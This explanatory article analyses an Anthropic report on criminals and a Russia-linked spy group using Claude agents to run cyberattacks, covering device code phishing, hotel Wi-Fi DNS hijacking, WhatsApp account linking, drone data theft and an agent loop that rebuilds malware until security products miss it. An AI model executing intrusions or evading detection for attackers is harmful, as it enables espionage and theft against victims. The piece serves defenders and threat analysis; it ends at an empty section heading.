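# Anthropic's September 2026 report on threat actors using Claude to automate cyberattacks

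## What did Anthropic report in September 2026?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that attackers were using Claude, the US company's family of AI models, to carry out and coordinate cyberattacks as well as to answer questions about them. This is the main cyber finding of the report, which covers abuse that Anthropic found on its own service and stopped. In a majority of the cyber operations described, Claude either executed parts of the attack directly, for instance by running commands on a victim's machines, or orchestrated it by dividing the work among several AI processes. Anthropic does not give the exact share. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), they had often become supervisors who no longer did the work by hand.

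Anthropic published the report on 10 September 2026. The PDF is 154 pages long, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026), and the cyber cases take up pages 4 to 40, about a quarter of it. The report also covers six other areas of harm: covert political influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training one AI model on another's answers without permission.

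Anthropic describes the period covered as "the past eight months" in the overview and "the past six months" at the start of the cyber section, but in both places it also gives the range as December 2025 to August 2026. The named months, which span up to nine months, are safer to rely on. In the overview, they refer to when Anthropic disrupted the activity, so some operations may have begun earlier.

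The attackers in the cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and points to safeguards on Mythos that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Anthropic could have missed some activity, but if its finding is right, the attackers did everything in these cases with less capable models.

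### One invented intrusion, stage by stage

The cases are hard to follow unless you know roughly a dozen terms, most of which can be illustrated with one hypothetical attack. Suppose one person wants to steal a freight company's customer records and demand money for not publishing them.

Security specialists call the stages of an attack like this a *kill chain*. Lists of the stages differ, but they run roughly from reconnaissance through break-in to data theft. Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted the term from military use in 2011, with the idea that a defender can stop an attack by breaking the chain at any stage.

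**Reconnaissance.** The attacker first needs to know which of the company's systems can be reached from the internet and who works there. A few years ago, the attacker might have asked a chatbot how to find out, then done the searching themselves. Now the attacker gives the whole job to an *agent*, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out many steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. Without tools, a model can only produce text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that an agent repeatedly gathers information, acts and checks the result, using what it learns from each step to choose the next.

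The software around the model that makes this possible is called *scaffolding*. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and links its steps together. *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with scaffolding. Anthropic built it for programmers, but its ability to edit files and run nearly any command its user could type is also useful to intruders. The attacker can add more scaffolding so that a lead agent gives parts of the search to several other agents at once and saves their findings for the next day's session.

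The attacker plans to target more companies after the freight company, so they save the reconnaissance routine as a *skill*, a set of instructions that a Claude agent loads to do a recurring task. Anthropic's *What are skills?* gives examples from office work, such as applying a company's brand guidelines to its documents. With the skill, the attacker can repeat the search on the next company without explaining it again.

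**Break-in.** An employee falls for a phishing message, which tricks its reader into giving access, and the attacker gets the employee's *session token*, the credential that keeps a user signed in after the password check. Anyone who copies the token can enter as that user without knowing the password. According to *Steal Web Session Cookie*, an entry in MITRE's widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, such a theft can also get around some forms of multi-factor authentication. The attacker has no *zero-day*, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed, and does not need one.

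**Keeping access and spreading.** Because tokens expire, the attacker puts an *implant* on the employee's laptop. An implant is malware that stays on a device to keep access to it. From the laptop, the agent moves to other machines in the company's network, which specialists call lateral movement. On one of them it finds an *API key*, a secret string that lets software use a paid service, such as an AI model, on its owner's account. Anthropic's *API key best practices* compares the key to a credit card number, because a thief can run up charges on it. If the freight company's key is for an AI service, the attacker can run the attack at the victim's expense and under the victim's name.

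The agent finds the customer database, copies it out of the network (exfiltration) and sorts the contents. The attacker reads a summary, decides how much to ask for and sends the demand.

Some time later the company's security staff find the implant and the internet address it sent the data to. Both are *indicators of compromise*, technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. *Indicator of Compromise*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers traces of attacks that are imminent, under way or already over. Other companies can search their own records for the same file and address, at least until the attacker changes them. The AI company might have noticed the attack sooner, because it runs *classifiers*, automated filters that judge whether requests to a model, or the model's answers, are harmful.

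Anthropic uses the term *uplift* for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. In the invented case, the attacker might finish in an afternoon instead of a fortnight (speed), target ten companies instead of one (scale), and find the valuable records in a system the attacker had never learned to use (depth). Uplift in a real case is an investigator's estimate, because nobody saw the same person attempt the same theft without AI. Anthropic says only that it "attempts to measure" uplift.

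Anthropic sees a more pronounced risk in attackers using AI across the whole kill chain (the stages of an attack) than in AI writing large numbers of exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. It accepts that such exploits are a danger, and many commentators worry about them most, but AI also lets attackers work faster and on more systems with fewer resources throughout an attack. The freight company's attacker, for example, used no new exploit, but gained by having AI do the searching, moving between systems and sorting that used to take up people's time.

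### The six groups

Anthropic labels each actor it has seen abusing AI a Generative Threat Group, or *GTG*, followed by a number. A group can be one person, as with GTG-50029, while the chapter on GTG-50014 covers several clusters of people with their own tools and methods. Anthropic says the case studies are unrelated.

Two names in the table were in use before the report. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear, that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless it is paid.

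| Group | Language or suspected origin | Motive | Victims or targets | Leading number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking operator; activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Espionage | Government, military and diplomatic bodies, mainly in Ukraine and Europe; drone companies | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, one of them French-speaking | Money, through data theft and extortion | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Data of roughly 200 organisations taken through one software provider |
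| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking, probably in Changsha, Hunan province | Espionage | Companies and government agencies in several regions | Roughly 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking | Money | Hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, later AI companies | Roughly 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| GTG-50021 | Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking | Money, through resale of stolen accounts | People looking for cheap access to Claude | Anthropic gives no figure |
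| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking person | Political | European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 tracked targets |

The numbers in the last column measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the groups. The figure for GTG-20006 includes organisations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as those it attacked. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* nevertheless reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations. GTG-10007 targeted about fifty, but Anthropic describes successful theft or access at only a handful. The figure of thirty AI companies counts attempts. GTG-50029 is the only case where Anthropic gives both the number of victims and the number of targets, and the attacker got into about one in three.

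The column on origin also needs careful reading, because an operator's language doesn't establish their nationality, let alone their employer. Anthropic writes that its attribution of GTG-20006 is "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Elsewhere in the report it refers to a state espionage operator without that qualification, and The Hacker News calls the group Russian state-sponsored. Press summaries also simplified other entries. CyberScoop attributes GTG-10007's search for software flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, whereas Anthropic identified two undergraduates among the operators of a larger team. The Hacker News applies the label GTG-50014 only to the French-speaking operator.

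### How Anthropic chose the cases

Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". They are the most notable and novel activity it has identified to date, and the cyber part presents only some of the operations its investigators disrupted. The finding at the top of the report is that a majority of the operations described relied on AI to execute or orchestrate the attack. The share among all attackers who use Claude could be much lower, because Anthropic picked these operations for being remarkable, and more autonomous use of AI is one of the things that would make a case remarkable. Martin points out that Anthropic gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects, so readers can't work out that share from the report.

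*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an earlier Anthropic study, gives some idea of the more ordinary cases. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted what each account did with AI into MITRE ATT&CK categories. The most common uses came before any break-in. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used the model to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Agent use was common, with 80% of the actors misusing Claude Code. Most of them seem to have used a capable agent to prepare attacks, and far fewer to work inside a victim's network, where many of the striking events in the September cases took place.

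Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more requests for help with work inside networks, including from people of low or middling skill. The September cases could therefore be early examples of something that is becoming common. The two sets of evidence cannot settle that, because they overlap by only about four months and the 832 accounts are not a random sample either. The researchers kept only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques.

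## How did the Russian-linked group use Claude against Ukraine and Europe?

GTG-20006 used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European governments and on companies that supply military drones. The group used AI to pick targets, build and run phishing campaigns, carry out parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic describes these methods in some detail, but it doesn't name any victims or specify what Claude did in several of the thefts.

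One of the operators was a Russian speaker with the online handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic refers to multiple operators without saying how many, though CyberScoop attributes the whole campaign to JackPoterz. The group's own toolkit consisted of two families of implants for Windows computers, a kit for breaking into phones, a tool that stole passwords saved in browsers, a phishing platform that imitated government organisations, and a console for managing hijacked accounts. AI workflows maintained these tools, and one workflow rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. The operators mostly stepped in to revise the Claude Code skills (saved instructions) behind the workflows.

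### The targets

Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Members of Ukraine's government, military and diplomatic staff appeared most often among the targets. The group was also repeatedly interested in drone technology and its supply chain, and it pursued people connected to US foreign policy. It had a few targets in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia, where it looked at government agencies concerned with shipping.

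Anthropic also reports that the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. This is hard to fit with the total of "more than 20". That total includes reconnaissance such as scanning, so the Ukrainian organisations alone should bring it above 24, without counting embassies or drone companies. "More than 20" would still be literally true, but an odd way to describe the total. Anthropic may have left out organisations that the group only scanned, or counted several offices of one ministry as one.

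The group used AI to work out which email and remote access systems an organisation ran and to gather public information about it. It used the results to build its lists of people to phish.

### Device code phishing

The group mainly got in through device code phishing, which abuses a genuine sign-in page. Typing a password is awkward on some devices, such as televisions and meeting-room screens, so they show a short code instead. The user enters the code on the service's normal sign-in page on a phone or laptop and signs in there. The service then gives the device a token that keeps it signed in.

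The weakness is that one person can request the code and another can enter it. An attacker can start a sign-in on their own computer and send the code to an official with a plausible reason to enter it. The official goes to the real Microsoft page, enters the code and their password, and approves any further check on their phone. According to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), a study of a campaign that closely matches GTG-20006's, the official has then authenticated the attacker's session, not their own.

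Much of the usual advice about phishing doesn't help here, because the web address is correct, the page is real, and the attacker doesn't need the password. Requiring confirmation on the victim's phone doesn't stop the attack either, because the victim willingly approves the sign-in. Microsoft recommends that organisations switch off device code sign-in wherever they can and restrict it everywhere else.

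GTG-20006 managed its device code phishing with a framework called "Embassy Kit", which was part of a larger platform for spying on cloud email. Anthropic reports that the group used AI to build and operate the platform behind its intrusions. It used some AI workflows to research and register web domains and then set up the servers for the phishing emails. It used others to send the emails and detect which victims fell for them.

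After a victim had signed in, the group used AI to automatically register its own devices with the victim's organisation. This helps an intruder keep access, because the organisation's systems may still accept a registered device after a token expires. The group also used AI to extract and organise stolen material, including whole exported mailboxes. In some intrusions, the AI ran commands on victims' systems, collected more credentials and moved from machine to machine, under the attackers' direction.

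The group obtained mail from at least eight organisations through the email platform. Anthropic identifies three of them by type: a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation. It doesn't give their countries, so readers can't tell how many of the eight were Ukrainian or European.

### Hotel Wi-Fi and DNS hijacking

Some people were easier to reach when they travelled, and Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The group had used administrators' credentials to change the companies' DNS records. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address a laptop needs to connect to it. In DNS hijacking, an attacker changes that address so that the laptop connects to the attacker's server instead.

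When guests joined the Wi-Fi at an affected hotel, their devices sent their traffic, IP address and a device identifier to the group's servers. The group could combine this with guest information it had stolen from hotel management systems to identify the people it wanted. It was particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers.

Hotel networks suit this kind of attack because guests expect an unfamiliar page when they connect. On this page, called a captive portal, they register or accept conditions before they can use the internet. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2026), a blog post on fake portals, describes what happens on a Windows computer. Windows detects that the network is blocking access and offers a link that opens the browser at an unencrypted address. The network is supposed to intercept that request and show its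 portal, but an attacker who controls the network can show a different page. Other attackers have used fake portals in recent years, so the idea didn't originate with this group or with AI.

GTG-20006 prepared *ClickFix* lures for the hotel guests, which are pages that show a made-up problem and persuade the visitor to fix it by installing or running something harmful. Microsoft saw fake browser and operating system updates, a fake driver repair tool and a fake Google verification check. Changing the DNS records doesn't infect anyone by itself, because the victim still has to download or run the malware (The Hacker News, 2026).

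That may not hold for iPhones. Anthropic lists an iOS exploit chain among the group's tools. Such a chain uses several software flaws one after another to take over a phone, and it can require less cooperation from the victim. Anthropic writes that the group had lures ready to deliver malware to Windows, Android and iOS devices, but doesn't report how many guests the group infected or whether any of them used an iPhone.

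From 16 July, some of the hotel pages also led to device code phishing. A guest trying to get online might be told to enter a code on a real Microsoft sign-in page. Microsoft doesn't consider the technique fundamentally new, but thinks people may be more likely to trust the request in this setting. A traveller who has just entered a room number and surname may not question a request for a code as well.

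### WhatsApp accounts and live cameras

WhatsApp lets people link a computer to their account to read and write messages on it. GTG-20006 abused this feature by linking victims' accounts to web browsers that ran without a visible window on its own machines. End-to-end encryption does not protect against this, because WhatsApp treats the linked browser as one of the owner's devices.

The group then exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian in bulk. It also suppressed read receipts, which show when someone has opened a message, so that victims wouldn't notice. Anthropic reports that the group targeted at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials this way. The report doesn't explain how the attackers established the link to the victims' accounts, or what part Claude played in building the system.

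The group also found flaws in how some camera streaming services checked what users were allowed to see. These flaws let it list the services' users, collect their tokens and watch their cameras live. Anthropic doesn't give the cameras' locations, so the intelligence value of the feeds is hard to judge.

### Drone technology and identity records

The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a company that makes military drones. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which lets a drone interpret what its cameras see. A development kit contains the software that other engineers need to build on a product.

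The attackers spent several days reverse-engineering the system. They learned its design, hardware parts and suppliers, along with details of a product the company hadn't announced. An adversary could use this information to copy the system, look for weaknesses in it or disrupt its supply of parts. Anthropic doesn't report what the group did with it.

Press accounts give two details that Anthropic's report doesn't. Martin writes that the spies used Claude to reverse-engineer the vision system. This is likely, since Anthropic reports that the group used AI throughout its operations, but Anthropic's description of those days doesn't mention Claude. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) describes Ukraine's drone industry as one of the main targets. Anthropic names Ukraine and military drone suppliers as the common theme but doesn't give the nationality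 of the companies that lost data.

The largest theft that Anthropic describes, by number of records, had no obvious connection with Ukraine. The group stole credentials for the VPN that staff at a North African government's technology authority use to connect from outside. It then took over the server that manages the authority's accounts. It stole the authority's credentials, more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic treats the case as an exception to the group's usual targeting and doesn't suggest a motive. Identity records can help a spy service find people or invent believable cover identities, but the case study doesn't show that the group wanted them for this.

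### What Microsoft found

Microsoft described much of this activity on 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic did. It called the hotel campaign CaptiveCrunch and the attackers Storm-2945. The findings below were in Microsoft's text on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report came out. Microsoft modified the page again on 5 October.

Microsoft dates Storm-2945's AI-supported operations to February 2026, when they included targeted device code phishing. The interference with hotel networks began in early May. *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a July alert from ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team, puts the start of that interference in June. However, the alert relied on reports published before Microsoft's.

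The two companies' accounts match on many points.

| | Anthropic on GTG-20006 | Microsoft on Storm-2945 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Device code phishing of government and diplomatic staff | Device code phishing and a related method |
| After the victim signs in | Attackers register their own devices and export mail | Attackers register devices and collect Microsoft 365 data |
| Hotel Wi-Fi | At least three Wi-Fi companies, through administrators' credentials | Many networks in several countries; the way in still under investigation |
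| Malware | Windows, Android and iOS | Windows, with signs of Android |
| Effect on security software | Malware freezes security updates | One tool locks the updates of Microsoft Defender |
| Use of AI | At every point in the operations | In a significant portion of the operations |

The Windows program that Anthropic lists as CloudSyncSvc may well be the group's main implant, which Microsoft calls CornFlake. On an infected computer, CornFlake poses as a "Cloud Sync Service", and the attackers' control panel is titled "CloudSync Console". CornFlake can record keystrokes, copy files and switch on the microphone and camera. A second program, ChocoShell, quickly collects passwords and session tokens that open the victim's cloud accounts. The control panel has separate logins for several operators, which also fits Anthropic's statement that JackPoterz was only one of them.

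Microsoft hadn't established how the attackers got into the hotel networks, but it noticed that many of those networks used similar equipment and management systems. It suspected that the attackers had access to a service the hotels shared, rather than breaking into each one separately. Anthropic's finding about the Wi-Fi companies supports that suspicion. ThaiCERT mentions another possible route, through Wi-Fi equipment whose management pages were open to the internet, and the group could have used both.

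ReliaQuest and Anthropic describe the victims differently. ReliaQuest, a security company, disclosed the hotel attacks first, on 23 July. According to The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says*, ReliaQuest found affected venues in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and thought that corporate travellers were the main targets. Anthropic points to people connected with Ukraine. Both could be right if the group collected data from everyone on a network, which ReliaQuest would have seen, and then selected the guests it cared about, which Anthropic could partly see. Anthropic's description of the matching with hotel records suggests that the group did this.

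### How strong is the link to Midnight Blizzard?

Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with" the public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, meaning only that its evidence fits a link others have made. It does not say that it traced the operators to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its published evidence for a Russian state connection is one operator's language and the group's methods and targets, which could also fit a different Russian agency or a contractor working for one. Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not published, since it can also see account and connection data. Reuters kept some of this caution by calling the campaign "suspected Russia-linked".

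Microsoft goes further and assesses that Storm-2945 is a part of Midnight Blizzard. It gives four main reasons:

- Storm-2945's techniques resemble those of Storm-2372, another Midnight Blizzard subgroup, which Microsoft tracked throughout 2025 and which also specialised in device code phishing.
- It collects email through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach data in Microsoft 365.
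- It approaches people through commercial messaging apps.
- Its victims are similar to Midnight Blizzard's.

None of these would prove much by itself. Other attackers use device code phishing, as Microsoft acknowledges, and anyone can copy a technique after a security company has described it. The combination is more persuasive, especially alongside the choice of victims, because attackers can change their tools more easily than they can change the information their employer wants. Microsoft also mentions "distinctive" technical overlaps, but too briefly for outsiders to judge how distinctive they are.

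Microsoft's and ReliaQuest's assessments both point to Russian intelligence, and the main disagreement is over which service was responsible. The Record notes that ReliaQuest saw a resemblance to APT28, the military intelligence hackers whom Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. The comparison was reasonable. In April, Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) had reported that Forest Blizzard was hijacking DNS requests through vulnerable home and small-office routers, and had been exploiting such devices since at least August 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the similarities but still attributed the attacks to Midnight Blizzard. Its judgement deserves more weight than ReliaQuest's because it knew the earlier campaign well and could compare both the phishing and the hotel attacks with earlier operations.

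The conclusion that the SVR used Claude for these attacks assumes that Anthropic and Microsoft were watching the same people, that those people belong to Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR. The similarities in the table make it very likely that the companies were watching the same people, although Anthropic links only the hotel method to CaptiveCrunch. The claim that these people belong to Midnight Blizzard rests mainly on Microsoft's assessment. Microsoft relies on the US and UK governments for the group's connection to the SVR, and neither company's account of this campaign adds new evidence about it.

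#### How independent are the two accounts?

Microsoft can see infected Windows computers and suspicious sign-ins to its cloud services, while Anthropic can see what the attackers asked Claude to do. When such different records match, that is good evidence that the phishing and the hotel attacks took place. ReliaQuest also reported on the hotel attacks. It published before Microsoft and leaned towards a different culprit, so it evidently wasn't repeating Microsoft's conclusions.

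However, the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence for the attribution. Anthropic relies on public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard, and its case study mentions only one public report on the campaign, Microsoft's. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on the investigation but doesn't explain which findings came from whom. News stories that cite both companies for the Russian link may therefore be citing Microsoft's judgement twice.

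The same problem affects the claim about AI. Microsoft says that AI supported a significant portion of the operations, but some of the information behind that statement could have come from Anthropic, so it may not be independent confirmation. Microsoft also found that ChocoShell's code contains full explanatory comments in a consistent style, which it thinks might be a sign of AI-assisted programming. That is evidence that some AI model helped write one tool, but not that the model was Claude or that AI ran commands inside victims' networks. The evidence for those claims comes from Anthropic. The thanks to OpenAI may mean that the group also used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft doesn't say so.

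#### The Kremlin's position

The Kremlin had rejected European accusations of hacking shortly before either company published. Российская газета's *Песков* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reports that on 14 July the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov dismissed EU and UK accusations as groundless and said they never came with evidence. The EU had just imposed sanctions on Russian individuals and organisations it accused of cyberattacks on Ukraine and EU countries. In June, President Vladimir Putin had complained that Europeans only call Russian responsibility "highly likely".

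Peskov was answering governments about earlier attacks, so his denial doesn't address the evidence on GTG-20006 or Storm-2945. Putin's complaint about cautious wording could also apply to "consistent with". But Microsoft gave reasons for its assessment and published technical traces of the campaign, which other investigators can compare with Russian operations they have seen.

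## How did AI help the group keep its malware undetected?

GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If any did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden from attackers to defenders, at least where the defence relies on recognising known files. The web version of its report doesn't include the speed or success rate of this process, so the size of the shift is unknown.

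### How signature detection works

A signature describes a known piece of malware in a form that security software can search for. The simplest kind is a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. Broader signatures describe code that several versions of a program share, so they can also catch new versions. Both kinds are *static* detections, because the software inspects the file without running it.

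A security company can write a signature only after someone finds a copy of the malware. Analysts then look for something that distinguishes it from legitimate software, and the company sends the signature to its customers in an update. The update comes too late for the first victims but protects later ones.

Getting around signatures used to take attackers a lot of time. Spy groups built their own tools and used them until defenders could recognise them. A programmer then had to work out what the security product had recognised, change it without breaking the malware, and test the result. Meanwhile, the group had to pause or risk discovery.

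Some viruses were already changing their own files in the early 1990s, but they followed fixed rules, which defenders could learn. A coding agent can read the program, see which change failed and try a different one.

### The rebuilding loop

The group's workflow had four steps:

1. Monitoring agents checked how well the group's tools avoided detection by known security products.
2. When a product detected a tool, agents modified and rebuilt it.
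3. If a product still detected the new version, the agents tried again.
4. Once a version passed, the group staged it on disposable servers, from which victims of its phishing and hotel Wi-Fi attacks would download it.

The group also used AI to monitor implants it had placed inside victims' networks. When a security product flagged an implant, the group used Claude to find and change the part that triggered the detection, then put the implant back.

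A person didn't have to start each repair, but the report is less clear about who released the new versions. Its overview of trends says the workflow rebuilt and redeployed the tools automatically. The case study also describes the rebuilding as autonomous, but says "the actor" used Claude to redeploy implants. Anthropic may be describing two workflows, or it may have worded one passage loosely.

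Malware that passed the agents' checks might still have been detected by a security product they hadn't tried, because the agents could only respond to detections they could observe. Anthropic says the agents were designed to continue until the malware passed, but doesn't report how often they succeeded.

### Has AI "inverted the cost"?

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new detection signature used to force the attackers into days of work. AI agents now do that work, while defenders still have to find the next version, analyse it and release another update.

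Anthropic states this as a fact, but adds that capable attackers can outpace traditional detection "at least in theory". At the start of the case study, it writes only that AI "threatens" defenders' ability to make attackers' work harder through "static detections alone". The weaker statements fit the published evidence better. Anthropic shows that one capable group built such a loop, but doesn't compare the loop's speed with that of security companies or estimate what either side spent.

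Martin thinks the effect on cybersecurity could be dramatic, and cites a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance expected the most advanced AI models to transform cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence, within months. Defenders can automate some of their work too. Microsoft, for example, sells AI tools that analyse suspicious files and scripts. If such tools help defenders produce signatures faster, attackers will have to rebuild their malware more often.

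The loop also exposed the group because its agents ran on Claude, where Anthropic could find and stop them. A programmer rewriting malware by hand on their own computer would have left no record with an AI company. Attackers could avoid this exposure by running a downloadable model on their own machines, if it was good enough for the job.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows why the speed of rebuilding matters. Suppose malware runs for a time T before security products detect it, and the attacker then needs a time R to build a version that evades them. If this cycle repeats, the malware is undetected for a fraction T/(T+R) of the time. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of what GTG-20006 achieved.

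| Invented case | T (time to detection) | R (time to rebuild) | Share of time undetected | Detections needed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding by hand | 10 days | 10 days | 50% | 1 or 2 |
| Automated rebuilding | 10 days | 1 hour | 99.6% | About 3 |
| Automated rebuilding, fast detection | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 360 |

Each detection puts the malware out of action for ten days in the first case but only an hour in the second, a delay that hardly matters to the attacker.

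In the third case, defenders catch up through speed alone. The share depends only on the ratio of T to R, so if attackers rebuild 240 times faster, defenders have to detect 240 times faster to get back to 50%. They would then have to produce 360 detections a month instead of one or two. The attacker would need just as many rebuilds, but agents would do them.

Defenders can do better by making each rebuild less likely to work. If an attempt still takes an hour but only one in 240 gets past the security product, the attacker needs an average of 240 hours, or ten days, to get a usable version. The share then falls back to 50%, even if defenders still take ten days to detect each version that passes. A detection that still works after a rebuild is much more useful than one that recognises a single file. If it recognises every new version immediately, T is zero and the malware never runs undetected.

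The model makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- **The attacker notices each detection immediately.** Defenders who recognise a tool can also keep quiet and watch how the attacker uses it.
- **Each detection reaches every computer at once.** Some of GTG-20006's malware froze security updates on victims' machines, which would keep new signatures from arriving. On those machines, T could be much longer.
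- **The attacker can replace the detected version.** Microsoft found that the control panel for CornFlake, the campaign's main implant, can send a new version to a computer where the old one is still running. If a security product has already removed the old one, the attacker may have to break in again.
- **Harm depends on the time spent undetected.** ChocoShell, the campaign's password stealer, is built to collect credentials quickly, and a thief can still use them after a security product has found the program. An hour may be all it needs.

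The first and third assumptions may overstate the attacker's advantage, and the other two may understate it. The model is useful for seeing what a faster rebuild changes, but not for estimating how much the group gained from it.

### Signs of AI in the malware

Microsoft saw the attackers "rapidly iterating" on CornFlake. They could customise features including the fake screens shown to victims, the data the malware collected and its defences against detection. The rapid iteration fits the loop Anthropic describes, but Microsoft doesn't attribute the new versions to AI.

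The control panel's step-by-step builder may also explain some of them. It lets an operator put together a new version of CornFlake by choosing settings, some of them meant to hinder detection. The builder could produce many different files without any help from AI, but it is less likely to explain changes to the underlying program, where a coding agent would be more useful.

The evidence of AI authorship is stronger for ChocoShell. Microsoft suspected that an AI model helped write it because the code is tidy and fully commented. The comments even explain individual decisions. This suggests AI help because AI models often explain their code at length, though some careful programmers do too.

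Some of the comments refer to specific Microsoft detection signatures. These comments seem more relevant to the loop than the tidy style is, because they show that the author was working around known detections. That information could have come from the monitoring agents or from a person testing the program by hand. Neither program shows that agents rebuilt it automatically, so the evidence for the loop still comes from Anthropic.

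*What ReversingLabs Found Before Anthropic's Midnight Blizzard Report* reports that ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malware, received five builds of a stager in 25 days, each with a different hash. A stager is a small program that prepares the way for the main malware. A human programmer could produce a build about every five days, and ReversingLabs acknowledges that its data can't show whether AI was responsible. The group may have made other builds that the company never received.

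ReversingLabs also compared the builds by fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar files are instead of whether they are identical. The five builds fell into two code variants, so at least in this small sample, most of the rebuilds didn't make the program look entirely new. A defender would have needed five exact hashes to block them all, but might have needed only two signatures based on the shared code.

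### Does behaviour-based detection work better?

Behaviour-based detection identifies malware by what it does when it runs. Rebuilding an implant changes how its file looks, but each version still has to survive a restart, collect data and send it to the attacker. Defenders mostly know these actions already, since Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique.

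Microsoft's advice on the campaign covers detecting both known files and suspicious behaviour. It includes one file hash for CornFlake and one for ChocoShell, but a rebuilt version of either program would not match. Many of the alerts it lists detect behaviour instead, such as a suspicious scheduled task or the apparent theft of passwords from a browser. Others detect unusual device code sign-ins. The sign-in alerts matter because the group's main phishing method didn't require malware, so there was often no file to recognise.

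Microsoft also offers a search for programs and archives that appear on a computer within two minutes of its check for a Wi-Fi sign-in page. The search can find a rebuilt implant because it doesn't depend on the file's contents, but Microsoft warns that some of the files it finds may be harmless. For example, a hotel guest might have downloaded a work document in a compressed folder. Behaviour-based detection therefore requires someone to investigate the results.

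Attackers can also adapt their behaviour. Microsoft found that ChocoShell tries to avoid one of Microsoft's behavioural detections. In principle, agents could test new versions against a behaviour-based product just as they test them against signatures. Evading it should usually be harder, because the malware has to achieve the same result through different actions. In the model, R would be longer, but a successful rebuild would still be possible.

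Published assessments from 2026 differ on how well this works. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026), writing for Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, concludes that existing behavioural detection and monitoring of computers stop AI-authored code before it runs. A month earlier, in *Experts warn hackers are using AI chatbots to write malware*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported researchers' view that defenders must change their approach, and asked how they can spot an attack when neither signatures nor behaviours are any use. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, a summary of research by Google, lists "morphing malware" among the threats and describes malware generated by language models as increasingly hard to track and stop.

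McBroom's conclusion is the most relevant to this question, but Palo Alto Networks sells the kind of protection McBroom favours. Malware that AI has written is also easier to stop than malware that AI keeps rewriting each time it is detected. To test a behaviour-based product against the harder case, researchers would have to let AI agents try to evade it and measure how long they took to produce malware that went undetected and still worked.

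Rebuilding apparently didn't hide GTG-20006's malware from everyone. ReversingLabs says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report came out, and Microsoft published its analysis of CornFlake and ChocoShell while the attacks were still going on.

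## How did criminals linked to ShinyHunters steal data from many victims?

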